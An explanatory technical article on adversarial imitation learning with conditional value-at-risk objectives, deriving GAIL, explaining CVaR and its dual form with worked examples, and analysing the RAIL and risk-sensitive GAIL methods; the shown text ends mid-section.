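# Risk-sensitive adversarial imitation learning with conditional value-at-risk objectives

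## What are adversarial imitation learning and conditional value-at-risk?

Imitation learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a driving program, from recorded demonstrations of a task. This avoids having to write down a reward for good behaviour, which is often the hard part. Adversarial imitation learning trains two models against each other. The policy chooses actions, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the standard method (GAIL).

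Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. GAIL controls a policy's average cost, but a surgical robot or self-driving car with a low average cost can still occasionally fail badly. Two extensions of GAIL therefore add CVaR to the objective. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) penalises the high-cost tail of the learner's own episodes, while *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) compares that tail with the demonstrator's.

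### Trajectory cost and the occupancy measure

Both extensions, like GAIL itself, describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and pays a cost $c(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy of this form is memoryless, since nothing that happened before the current state affects the choice. One run from start to finish is a trajectory $\tau$, and its cost is

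$$C(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. The policy and the environment both involve chance, so the trajectory cost of a policy is a random variable, $C^\pi$.

The occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=\sum_t \gamma^t\, P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a \mid \pi).$$

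To get the mean trajectory cost, take the expected cost at each step, discount it, and add up the steps. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$E[C^\pi]=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}P(s_t=s,a_t=a\mid\pi)\,c(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

So the mean cost is linear in the occupancy measure. If braking hard on ice has a cost of 5 and a policy does it an average of 0.4 times per episode after discounting, that state-action pair adds 2 to the mean cost, whether the braking is spread across all episodes or concentrated in a few bad ones. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same mean cost under every cost function.

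Ho and Ermon also use the fact that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one memoryless policy. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives that policy's action probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, cite the classical result that even if the demonstrator has memory, as a person would, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure. A memoryless learner can therefore match the demonstrator's average cost.

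### From the least favourable cost to GAIL

The learner does not know the demonstrator's cost function. A cautious way round this is to find the cost under which the learner looks worst next to the demonstrator $\pi_E$, and then pick the policy that makes this worst comparison as mild as possible:

$$\min_\pi\max_{c}\; E[C_c^\pi]-E[C_c^{\pi_E}] \;=\; \min_\pi\max_c \sum_{s,a}\big(d^\pi(s,a)-d^{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a).$$

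The right-hand side uses the linearity just derived, and it turns a question about unknown costs into one about two occupancy measures.

The gap depends on which costs the inner maximisation may choose from. If costs are unlimited, any mismatch lets the gap grow without bound, so the learner must match the demonstrator exactly. If costs must lie between −1 and 1, the worst cost is +1 wherever the learner goes more often than the demonstrator and −1 wherever it goes less often, and the gap equals the total absolute difference between the two measures. Older methods allowed only weighted sums of hand-chosen features. Ho and Ermon point out that these methods scale to large problems but may fail to imitate when the features cannot express a cost that explains the demonstrator. Exact matching is a problem in large environments because a finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs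 at zero, and a learner that matched those zeros would have to avoid every pair that merely happened not to appear in the data.

GAIL allows any negative cost function but subtracts a penalty from the gap. The penalty is the demonstrator's expected discounted total of $-c-\log(1-e^{c})$, which looks arbitrary until one writes $c=\log D$ with $D$ between 0 and 1. Writing $E_\pi[f]$ for the expected discounted sum of $f(s,a)$ along a trajectory of $\pi$, the penalised gap becomes

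$$E_\pi[c]-E_{\pi_E}[c]-E_{\pi_E}\big[-c-\log(1-e^c)\big]=E_\pi[\log D]+E_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)].$$

The two terms in $E_{\pi_E}[c]$ cancel, and what remains is the usual score for a classifier that labels state-action pairs as the learner's (high $D$) or the demonstrator's (low $D$). Adding a reward for randomness in the policy gives GAIL's objective:

$$\min_\pi\max_{D}\; E_\pi[\log D(s,a)]+E_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\kappa H(\pi).$$

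$H(\pi)$ is the policy's discounted entropy, which is higher when its actions are less predictable, and $\kappa\ge0$ is the weight on this entropy. The classifier $D$ is called the discriminator.

Ho and Ermon instead derived this formula from inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers a cost function from the demonstrations and then trains a policy on that cost. They proved that for any convex penalty, the two stages together yield the same policy as a single min-max problem like the one above. The result is useful in practice because many inverse methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the cost.

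### What the discriminator measures

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is $D^*=d^\pi/(d^\pi+d^{\pi_E})$. A pair that the learner visits three times as often as the demonstrator gets $D^*=0.75$ and a learned cost of $\log 0.75\approx-0.29$. If the demonstrator visits the pair three times as often instead, the cost is $\log 0.25\approx-1.39$. The cost is lower for pairs that the learner visits too rarely compared with the demonstrator, so reducing it moves the learner towards those pairs.

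Substituting $D^*$ back into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This is the sum of each measure's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the average of the two. (Ho and Ermon leave out the customary factor of one half.) It is zero exactly when the measures agree and reaches its maximum whenever they have no state-action pairs in common. A learner that always stops one centimetre from the demonstrator's position can therefore get the same score as one that stops a kilometre away.

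The Wasserstein distance does register how far apart they are. Lacotte and colleagues, following an earlier variant of GAIL called InfoGAIL, define it as

$$W(d^\pi,d^{\pi_E})=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F_1}E_\pi[f(s,a)]-E_{\pi_E}[f(s,a)],$$

where $\mathcal F_1$ contains the functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance between state-action pairs. This is the original worst-case cost gap again, with a smoothness limit on the cost in place of GAIL's penalty. For two distributions of equal total mass it equals the least work needed to move one onto the other, counting mass times distance.

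In large environments both the policy and the discriminator are neural networks, and training alternates between them:

1. Run the current policy and collect its trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that raises the objective, using these trajectories and the demonstrator's.
3. Treat $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost, and take a policy step that lowers its expected discounted total.

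For the third step, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation because the gradient estimates are noisy. This method limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update. The demonstrator supplies a fixed set of trajectories at the start and answers no queries after that.

The experiments tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrators trained on each task's true cost. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, GAIL almost always reached at least 0.7 on the harder physics tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid with many joints, it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning (ordinary supervised learning of actions from states) never passed 0.6. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL needs few demonstrations, but it required about as much interaction with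 the environment as training the demonstrators on the true cost did.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The linearity that makes GAIL work belongs to the mean, and nothing in the derivation controls the rest of the distribution of $C^\pi$. Describing the expensive end takes two more quantities. Let $\alpha$ be the tail fraction, the share of worst trajectories under consideration. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost level at which that worst share begins:

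$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{z : P(C\le z)\ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

CVaR is the average cost of the costliest fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories. At $\alpha=1$ it is the mean cost of all trajectories, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the largest possible cost.

Papers use $\alpha$ in opposite ways, which can easily cause errors. Santara and colleagues use it as a confidence level, so their setting of 0.9 refers to the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. Lacotte and colleagues use it as the tail fraction and would write 0.1 for the same tail. A factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$ in the first convention therefore equals $1/\alpha$ in the second. Lazzati and Metelli also use the tail fraction, but they work with returns (total reward), where low values are bad. Their CVaR averages the lowest $\alpha$ fraction of returns, so a larger value is better. Changing the sign of the return turns it into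 a cost and makes the two definitions agree.

Computing CVaR looks as though it should require finding VaR first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that a single minimisation gives both:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac1\alpha E\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. To see why this works, raise $\nu$ by a tiny amount. The first term goes up by that amount, and the second goes down by the same amount times $P(C>\nu)/\alpha$. So raising $\nu$ pays as long as more than a fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories cost more than $\nu$, and stops paying after that. The turning point is VaR. At that point the second term adds the average excess over VaR across the worst $\alpha$, and the sum is the tail average. If the minimum is flat, VaR is its left end.

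The expression is convex in $\nu$, and an average over sampled trajectories can estimate its expectation. An algorithm can therefore adjust $\nu$ during training along with its other parameters.

### Ten episodes, and a definition that fails

Suppose nine of ten episodes have a cost of 10 and the tenth has a cost of 110. The mean cost is $(9\times10+110)/10=20$. With a tail fraction of 0.2, the worst 20% of episodes are the one at 110 and any one of those at 10, and their average cost is 60.

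The minimisation formula gives the same result. VaR is 10, because at least 80 per cent of episodes cost 10 or less. For $\nu$ below 10, the expression in braces equals $100-4\nu$, which falls as $\nu$ rises. Between 10 and 110, it equals $55+0.5\nu$, which rises with $\nu$. The minimum is therefore 60, at $\nu=10$.

Many papers define CVaR in words as the average of costs at or above VaR. In this example every episode costs at least 10, the VaR, so that definition averages all ten and gives 20, the ordinary mean. Changing "at or above" to "above" leaves only the catastrophic episode and gives 110. Both wordings fail because nine episodes tie at VaR, while the worst 20 per cent consists of the catastrophic episode and only one of those nine.

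Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, dealt with ties, which their earlier paper had assumed away. Their general definition splits the probability at VaR and includes only the part needed to fill the tail. In the example, the single bad episode makes up half of the tail's probability and the tied episodes make up the other half, so CVaR is $0.5\times10+0.5\times110=60$. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, reached the same quantity by subtracting the surplus probability at VaR. They also showed that it changes continuously with the tail fraction, while the "at or above" average can jump. With these ten episodes, CVaR is $10+10/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ from 0.1 up, and 110 below that. The "at or above" average stays at 20 down to $\alpha=0.1$ and then jumps to 110.

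Santara and colleagues equate the "at or above" definition with the minimisation formula, which is correct only when no such tie exists. The error doesn't affect their training objective, which uses the minimisation formula. It could distort an evaluation that applied the "at or above" definition to a task where most successful episodes end with the same score.

VaR alone would be a poor substitute for CVaR. If the bad episode had a cost of 1,010 instead of 110, VaR at 0.2 would still be 10, while CVaR would rise from 60 to 510.

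### CVaR as a limited adversary

CVaR has a second formula, its dual form, in which someone may change how likely each trajectory is:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi)=\max_{\zeta}\;E\big[\zeta(\tau)\,C(\tau)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\zeta(\tau)\le\tfrac1\alpha,\;\; E[\zeta(\tau)]=1.$$

The weight $\zeta(\tau)$ multiplies the probability of trajectory $\tau$. It can be at most $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must still add up to one. CVaR is the highest average cost that such weights can produce. With $\alpha=0.2$, the maximum weight is 5, so the bad episode in the example can go from probability 0.1 to 0.5. The low-cost episodes share the remaining 0.5, and the average cost is again 60.

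This form also has to account for ties. Lacotte and colleagues give a worst-case weight of $1/\alpha$ to trajectories whose cost exceeds VaR and zero to all others. In the example, the weighted probabilities then sum to only 0.5, so the episodes tied at VaR must supply the other 0.5.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connected this reweighting to errors in the model of the environment. In their setup, an adversary multiplies some transition probabilities up and others down at each step, and the product of the multipliers along any trajectory may not exceed a budget $\eta$. They proved that the worst expected cost this adversary can cause equals CVaR at tail fraction $1/\eta$. Suppose the budget is 5 and an accident requires a skid and then a missed barrier. The adversary could make the skid 2.5 times as likely and the miss twice as likely,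 but it could not make each five times as likely, because the product would be 25. A policy with low CVaR therefore has low expected cost even if the true transition probabilities differ from the assumed ones, provided the errors stay within the budget.

This puts CVaR between two older ways of handling uncertainty, expectations and worst-case analysis. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) describes expectations as suited to long-run operation, where ups and downs average out, and worst-case analysis as considering only the worst outcome, however improbable. A budget of 1 allows no tampering and gives the expectation, while an unlimited budget gives the worst case. The adversarial view is still in use. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) trains policies on low-return trajectories from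 a generative model that acts as the adversary.

The guarantee does not cover accidents that the original model rules out, because the adversary can only multiply their probability, and five times zero is still zero. When the policy picks actions at random, the trajectory weights $\zeta$ also cover unlucky action draws, so not all of the adversary's budget goes to errors in the environment model.

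Reweighting the trajectories also changes how often each state-action pair occurs. Lacotte and colleagues call the resulting occupancy measure "distorted". Under the worst-case weights, CVaR is the sum of $c(s,a)$ over this measure, just as the mean is the sum over the ordinary one. But those weights depend on the total cost of whole trajectories, which can't be recovered from the ordinary occupancy measure because it doesn't show which visits happened in the same episode.

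## Why can a learner match the demonstrator's average cost and miss its tail?

An episode usually has a very high cost because several high-cost actions occur in it. The occupancy measure doesn't show which actions occur in the same episode, so policies with the same occupancy measure can have very different tails.

### Three policies with one occupancy measure

Take a task with a single state, two steps and no discounting. At each step the agent picks one of two actions, which cost 0 and 1. Three policies for this task are:

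- The balanced policy flips a fair coin to choose its first action and then takes the other one.
- The independent policy flips a fair coin at each step.
- The repeating policy flips a fair coin once and takes the same action twice.

All three take each action once per episode on average, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same mean cost of 1. Their tails differ:

| Policy | Total cost of an episode | Mean | CVaR at tail fraction 0.5 |
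|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Repeating | 0 or 2, with probability 1/2 each | 1 | 2 |

For the independent policy, the worst half of episodes is the quarter that cost 2 and an equal number that cost 1, so their average cost is 1.5.

GAIL's discriminator cannot distinguish these policies. Its input is a single state-action pair, and each pair is equally common under all three policies, so its best output is 0.5 everywhere. Changing the cost function doesn't help either, since the three policies would still have equal mean costs.

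Only the independent policy is memoryless, because in the other two the second action depends on the first. A memoryless learner that matches the occupancy measure of any of the three, and therefore its average cost, must be the independent policy. If the demonstrator was balanced, like a driver who takes one risk on a trip and is careful afterwards, the learner is riskier, with a tail cost of 1.5 against the demonstrator's 1. If the demonstrator was repeating, like a driver with good days and bad days, the learner is safer, with a tail cost of 1.5 against 2.

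Longer episodes widen these differences. In a 100-step episode where the balanced policy takes each action exactly 50 times, all three policies have a mean cost of 50. CVaR at 0.5 is 50 for the balanced policy, about 54 for the independent one and 100 for the repeating one. The independent policy's coin flips mostly cancel out over a long episode, but the repeating policy has no later flips to offset its first.

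This can happen even when the demonstrator is deterministic. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, give another example with one state and two actions, one that continues the episode and one that ends it. The demonstrator continues a fixed number of times and then stops. If it continues nine times and each step costs 1, with no discounting, every episode costs exactly 10. The memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure can't base its action on the number of steps taken, so it stops with probability 1/10 at each step. Its episodes also cost 10 on average, but the worst tenth of them average about 32.

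Laroche and colleagues proved that such a memoryless counterpart can produce every finite trajectory that the original policy can. In a task of fixed length, its worst possible cost is therefore at least as high as the demonstrator's. The learner that looked safer than the repeating demonstrator loses its advantage at tail fractions of 0.25 or less, where both have a CVaR of 2.

### The 1/α factor

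In practice a learner only gets close to the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Lacotte and colleagues asked how large the CVaR gap can be when the two measures are within Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of each other. They define the worst case as

$$\Delta=\sup_{\pi,\,p,\,p_0}\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal F_1}\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_f^{\pi})-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_f^{\pi_E})\quad\text{subject to}\quad W(d^\pi,d^{\pi_E})\le\delta,$$

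where $p$ stands for the environment's transition probabilities, $p_0$ for the distribution of starting states, and $f$ for a cost function from $\mathcal F_1$, the set that defines the Wasserstein distance. Their Theorem 3 states that

$$\Delta\ge\frac{\delta}{\alpha}.$$

The definition of that distance limits the gap in mean cost to $\delta$ under the same constraint. The tail gap can thus be at least $1/\alpha$ times the largest possible mean gap. This factor is about 3.3 at $\alpha=0.3$, the tail fraction in their experiments, and 20 at $\alpha=0.05$. With $\delta=0.1$, the worst-case CVaR gap is at least 0.33 in the first case and at least 2 in the second.

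A one-step task shows where the factor comes from. The action is a number, and its cost equals that number. The demonstrator always picks 0. The learner also picks 0, except that with probability $\alpha$ it picks $\delta/\alpha$. Turning one distribution into the other means moving a mass of $\alpha$ over a distance of $\delta/\alpha$, so they are exactly $\delta$ apart. The learner's mean cost is $\delta$, but all of it comes from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, which each cost $\delta/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the learner picks 2 in one episode out of twenty and 0 in the rest.

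The published proof uses distributions over whole trajectories. If two policies have trajectory distributions within $\delta$ of each other, their occupancy measures are also within $\delta$. The policies that meet the trajectory condition are therefore a subset of those that meet the occupancy condition, and the worst case over the subset is a lower bound on the worst case over the larger set. Lacotte and colleagues take the worst-case value for the subset, $\delta/\alpha$, from an existing theorem on risk measures.

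When distance is measured between the distributions of total cost, $1/\alpha$ is also the upper limit. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, proved that

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y)\big|\le\frac1\alpha\,W(X,Y)$$

for any two random costs $X$ and $Y$. (They use $\alpha$ as a confidence level, so their version has $1-\alpha$ in the denominator.) The proof starts from the minimisation formula for CVaR. For a fixed $\nu$, the quantity $\nu+(C-\nu)^+/\alpha$ changes by at most $1/\alpha$ when $C$ changes by one unit. Its average under $X$ therefore differs from its average under $Y$ by at most $W(X,Y)/\alpha$. This holds for every $\nu$, so it holds for the minimum too.

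Closeness of occupancy measures gives no such upper limit. In the two-step task, the balanced and independent policies have a distance of zero and a CVaR gap of 0.5. A small change to the task shows that the limit also fails when both policies are memoryless. Suppose the second step takes place in one of two states 0.01 apart, depending on the first action, and the two actions are one unit apart. The balanced policy is now memoryless, because the current state reveals the first action. A learner that ignores the difference between the two states and flips a coin has an occupancy measure only 0.005 away from the balanced policy's, yet its CVaR at 0.5 is still higher by 0.5, which is fifty times $\delta/\alpha = 0.01$.

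Theorem 3 is a lower bound on the worst case. It shows that no guarantee based on $\delta$ alone can keep the CVaR gap below $\delta/\alpha$ for every task. It doesn't estimate the gap on a particular task, where the dynamics are fixed and the cost function wasn't chosen to make the learner do badly. Lacotte and colleagues conclude from the theorem that risk-sensitive imitation needs new algorithms. That is reasonable for anyone who wants a guarantee, but it leaves open whether GAIL's tails are poor in practice. Santara and colleagues reported poor tails, but Lacotte and colleagues did not see them with the same GAIL code.

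### When an exact match is enough

Suppose now that the demonstrator is memoryless and the learner matches its occupancy measure exactly. The demonstrator's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the same at every visit, so it comes out of the sum over time:

$$d^{\pi_E}(s,a)=\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi_E)\,\pi_E(a|s)=\pi_E(a|s)\sum_{a'}d^{\pi_E}(s,a').$$

Dividing by the last sum recovers $\pi_E(a|s)$ in every state that the demonstrator visits. The memoryless learner has the same occupancy measure, so the same calculation yields the same action probabilities in those states. The two policies may differ only in states that neither visits.

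The tail follows from the probability of a whole trajectory, which is

$$P(\tau\mid\pi)=p_0(s_0)\prod_t\pi(a_t|s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The learner and the demonstrator choose actions with the same probabilities, and the environment determines the starting states and transitions for both. Each trajectory therefore has the same probability under both policies. For any cost function, the two policies then have the same distribution of trajectory cost and the same CVaR at every tail fraction. In this setting, plain GAIL would reproduce the demonstrator's tail without a CVaR term if it matched the demonstrator exactly.

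The first step fails when the demonstrator has memory. The demonstrator's action probabilities in a given state then depend on what happened earlier, and the division returns their average. The balanced policy's first action determines its second, but each second action has probability one half when averaged over both histories, so the learner chooses between them with equal probability.

A tail gap can therefore arise because the learner did not match the occupancy measure exactly or because the demonstrator used memory that the learner lacks.

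### Errors from limited data and training

Some mismatch is inevitable, since exact matching is impractical with a finite dataset. Theoretical work on adversarial imitation divides the resulting error further. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) has a proof that bounds the error of estimating the demonstrator from a finite dataset separately from the error of imperfect policy optimisation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, proved for their algorithm that the imitation gap shrinks at least in proportion to $1/K+1/N$, where $K$ is the number of episodes the learner runs and $N$ the number of demonstrations. (Their gap includes penalty terms on the policy and the reward, with fixed weights.)

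These results concern expected reward, and a learner with a small error in the mean can still have a large error in the tail. Suppose every episode of the demonstrator has a cost of 10. The learner also has a cost of 10 in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the other it has an accident, with a cost of 110. Its mean cost is 11, only 1 above the demonstrator's, but its CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.05 is 30, which is 20 above the demonstrator's.

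Demonstrations are also scarcest for rare situations. If a hazard occurs in 1 per cent of episodes, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 demonstrations contain no example of it. In that case, the learner has no record of how the demonstrator handles the hazard, even if the demonstrator handles it perfectly.

### Errors from the demonstrator's memory

More data does not remove the second kind of error. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes tasks where the right action depends on a cue that has disappeared or on how many repetitions the robot has completed. The same camera image then requires incompatible actions at different times, and a memoryless policy has to average over them.

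In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call human demonstrators "inevitably non-Markovian" because people draw on earlier observations and unrecorded preferences, even when they try not to. They experiment with policies that, as is common in robotics, predict a sequence of actions and carry out many of them before observing the scene again. Committing to a sequence substitutes for memory. In the two-step task, for example, a policy that picked both actions at the start could copy the repeating demonstrator without remembering anything.

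Zeng and colleagues trained policies that received only the two latest observations on four simulated tasks, and compared demonstrators with and without memory. When the demonstrator had no memory, the benefit of committing to several actions at a time largely disappeared, and the policies did best with a new observation after every action. Policies with a long enough record of past observations also did best that way. The experiments show that the demonstrator's memory affects imitation, but they measured how often the robot succeeded, not the effect on tail costs.

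Lazzati and Metelli ran a simulation that separates the two kinds of error more directly. They generated 50 small random tasks with two states, two actions and five steps, and trained a memoryless policy by behavioural cloning. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between its return distribution and the demonstrator's, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 5:

| Demonstrations | Demonstrator with memory | Memoryless demonstrator |
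|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.085 |
| 300 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.068 | 0.003 |

With 20 demonstrations the two columns are close, so most of the error comes from limited data. With 10,000, the error has almost vanished for the memoryless demonstrator but has levelled off for the one with memory. The remaining error is small on average, at 0.068, but varied a lot between tasks (standard deviation 0.058). By the $1/\alpha$ bound, a distance of 0.068 allows a CVaR gap of up to 0.23 at $\alpha=0.3$ and up to 1.36 at $\alpha=0.05$. These results come from cloning on toy tasks, but the same limit applies to any memoryless learner, including one trained with GAIL.

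### What a CVaR term can change

A CVaR term can help with the first kind of error because it changes how training ranks imperfect policies. The learner that has one accident in 100 episodes has a mean cost of 11, the same as a clumsier learner with a cost of 11 in every episode, so an objective based on the mean ranks them equally. At a tail fraction of 0.05 their CVaRs are 30 and 11, so giving CVaR any positive weight ranks the clumsier learner higher. The learner never sees the true cost, so the term helps only to the extent that the learned cost is high in episodes where the true cost is high. The term also can't supply demonstrations of hazards that are missing from the dataset.

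Suppose a memoryless learner imitates the balanced demonstrator and chooses the costly action with probability $q$ at each step. If it knew the true cost, it could lower its CVaR at 0.5 to the demonstrator's value of 1 by setting $q=0.25$. Its mean cost would then be 0.5 instead of 1, but it would no longer be imitating the demonstrator, who takes both actions equally often.

An imitator has no information about which action is costly. Suppose it minimises its gap to the demonstrator in mean cost plus $\lambda$ times CVaR, under whichever cost function makes that gap largest. If it chooses either action more than half the time, both its mean cost and its CVaR rise under a cost function that penalises that action. The best memoryless policy therefore still chooses each action with probability 0.5, however large $\lambda$ is, and its CVaR at level 0.5 stays at 1.5. A learner that could remember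 its first action would reduce this CVaR to 1 by copying the demonstrator exactly.

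## How does RAIL push down the learner's tail?

RAIL keeps GAIL's objective and adds a penalty on the learner's highest-cost episodes, using the discriminator's output as the cost. Santara and colleagues wanted to reduce tail risk "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences" while keeping GAIL's average performance. Earlier work had tried to estimate those preferences from demonstrations. RAIL does not, and its penalty does not depend on how often the expert's own episodes go badly.

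### The objective

The penalty needs a cost for each whole episode. Santara and colleagues build it from the discriminator:

$$C_D(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\,c\big(D(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $c$ is any increasing function. With $\alpha$ as the tail fraction, RAIL's objective is

$$\min_{\pi,\nu}\max_D\; -H(\pi)+E_\pi[\log D]+E_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)]+\lambda\Big\{\nu+\frac1\alpha E\big[(C_D^\pi-\nu)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

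- The first three terms are GAIL's objective, made up of the entropy reward and the discriminator's score.
- The expression in braces is the minimisation formula for the CVaR of the learner's $C_D$, with $\nu$ as the estimate of VaR.
- The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the tail counts. Santara and colleagues used values from 0.25 to 0.75, and $\lambda=0$ gives GAIL.

Although $c$ can be any increasing function, the choice affects which episodes land in the tail, because an increasing function preserves the order of single steps but not of sums. Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.5 and 0.5 in one two-step episode, and 0.9 and 0.1 in another. With $c=\log D$ the undiscounted costs are −1.39 and −2.41, so the first episode is worse. With $c=-\log(1-D)$ they are 1.39 and 2.41, so the second is worse. The choice also determines how episode length affects the total cost. Under $\log D$, which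 is always negative, each further step lowers the total, so episodes cut short by a fall tend to land in the tail. Under $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, each further step raises the total, so long episodes tend to land there instead.

Lacotte and colleagues take $c=\log D$ in their analysis of RAIL. This is the natural choice, since GAIL's policy step already uses that cost.

### What the discriminator gains from the tail term

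With this choice, the dual form of CVaR combines the learner's two terms into one:

$$E_\pi[\log D]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_D^\pi)=\max_\zeta\,E\Big[\big(1+\lambda\zeta(\tau)\big)\sum_t\gamma^t\log D(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

At $\lambda=0.5$ and a tail fraction of 0.1, each episode in the learner's worst tenth has a weight of $1+0.5\times10=6$, while every other learner episode and every demonstrator episode has a weight of 1. The discriminator therefore increases its objective most by giving high outputs to behaviour in the learner's worst episodes. Only the ordinary demonstrator term counteracts this, and it gives no extra weight to the demonstrator's worst episodes, even if they contain the same behaviour.

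For given trajectory weights, let $d_\zeta^\pi$ be the learner's reweighted occupancy measure. The best discriminator is then

$$D^*=\frac{d^\pi+\lambda d_\zeta^\pi}{d^\pi+\lambda d_\zeta^\pi+d^{\pi_E}}.$$

For example, a driver might choose a route once a day and take a detour one day in ten. If a learner copied this exactly, GAIL's discriminator would output 0.5 for both routes. In RAIL, with the same $\lambda$ and tail fraction, the detours can fill the whole tail. The reweighted measure then puts all its mass on the detour, and the discriminator outputs $(0.1+0.5)/(0.1+0.5+0.1)\approx0.86$ for it and still outputs 0.5 for the usual route. The detour therefore has the higher learned cost, even though the learner takes it as often as the demonstrator does.

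The learner can lower its loss by taking the detour less. If we leave out the entropy term and compute CVaR separately for each discriminator, the best policy takes the detour on about 5 per cent of days, half the demonstrator's rate. This is true whether the detour is dangerous or lets the driver avoid a dangerous road, because the calculation doesn't include the true cost. But at a tail fraction of 0.5 and $\lambda=1$, the best learner takes the detour slightly more often than the demonstrator, on about 11 per cent of days. If it took the detour less often than that, the discriminator would do best with a cost function that penalises the usual route.

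The example also shows why $-\log(1-D)$ would be a bad choice for $c$. The discriminator could then raise the objective without limit by moving its output for the detour towards 1, because the tail term would grow faster than the demonstrator term fell.

### Reweighted learner, ordinary demonstrator

Lacotte and colleagues generalise this into a reading of the whole algorithm. They define the mean-CVaR of the learner's cost as

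$$\rho(C_D^\pi)=\frac{E[C_D^\pi]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_D^\pi)}{1+\lambda},$$

and write RAIL as

$$\min_\pi\; -H(\pi)+(1+\lambda)\max_D\Big\{\rho(C_D^\pi)+E_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)]\Big\}.$$

In terms of occupancy measures, the second part becomes, up to a constant, $(1+\lambda)$ times the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence between any of the learner's reweighted measures and the demonstrator's ordinary one. Each reweighted measure is a mixture of the learner's ordinary measure, with weight $1/(1+\lambda)$, and a tail-weighted one, with weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Lacotte and colleagues conclude that RAIL ignores the demonstrator's risk.

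Their formula is not quite the one that Santara and colleagues published. Multiplying out the factor $1+\lambda$ gives

$$E_\pi[\log D]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_D^\pi)+(1+\lambda)\,E_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)].$$

The last term has a weight of 1 in the original, so the restatement adds $\lambda E_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)]$, which Lacotte and colleagues kept in the published conference version. The original gives the learner's side of the classification problem a total weight of $1+\lambda$ and the demonstrator's side a weight of 1, which produces a lopsided version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

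The difference doesn't undermine their conclusion. For episodes of fixed length, the lopsided divergence is also smallest when its two arguments agree, and these are still a reweighted learner measure and an ordinary demonstrator measure. The best detour rate in the driving example is about 5 per cent with either weighting. However, the sizes of the losses and the balance between the discriminator and the entropy term do change, so the same $\lambda$ may give different policies in the two versions.

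Lazzati and Metelli describe RAIL as matching the demonstrator's expected return while optimising CVaR. This fits the stated aim, but a memoryless learner can't pursue the two goals independently, because an exact match of occupancy measures fixes its policy and leaves no freedom to improve its tail. To improve the tail, RAIL has to match the demonstrator less closely, as the driver's imitator does when it halves the detours.

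### A penalty on variation

In the two-step task from the previous section, the balanced, independent and repeating policies all take each of two actions once per episode on average. RAIL's demonstrator term is therefore the same whichever of them supplies the demonstrations. At $\lambda=1$ and a tail fraction of 0.5, without the entropy term, their losses above the minimum are:

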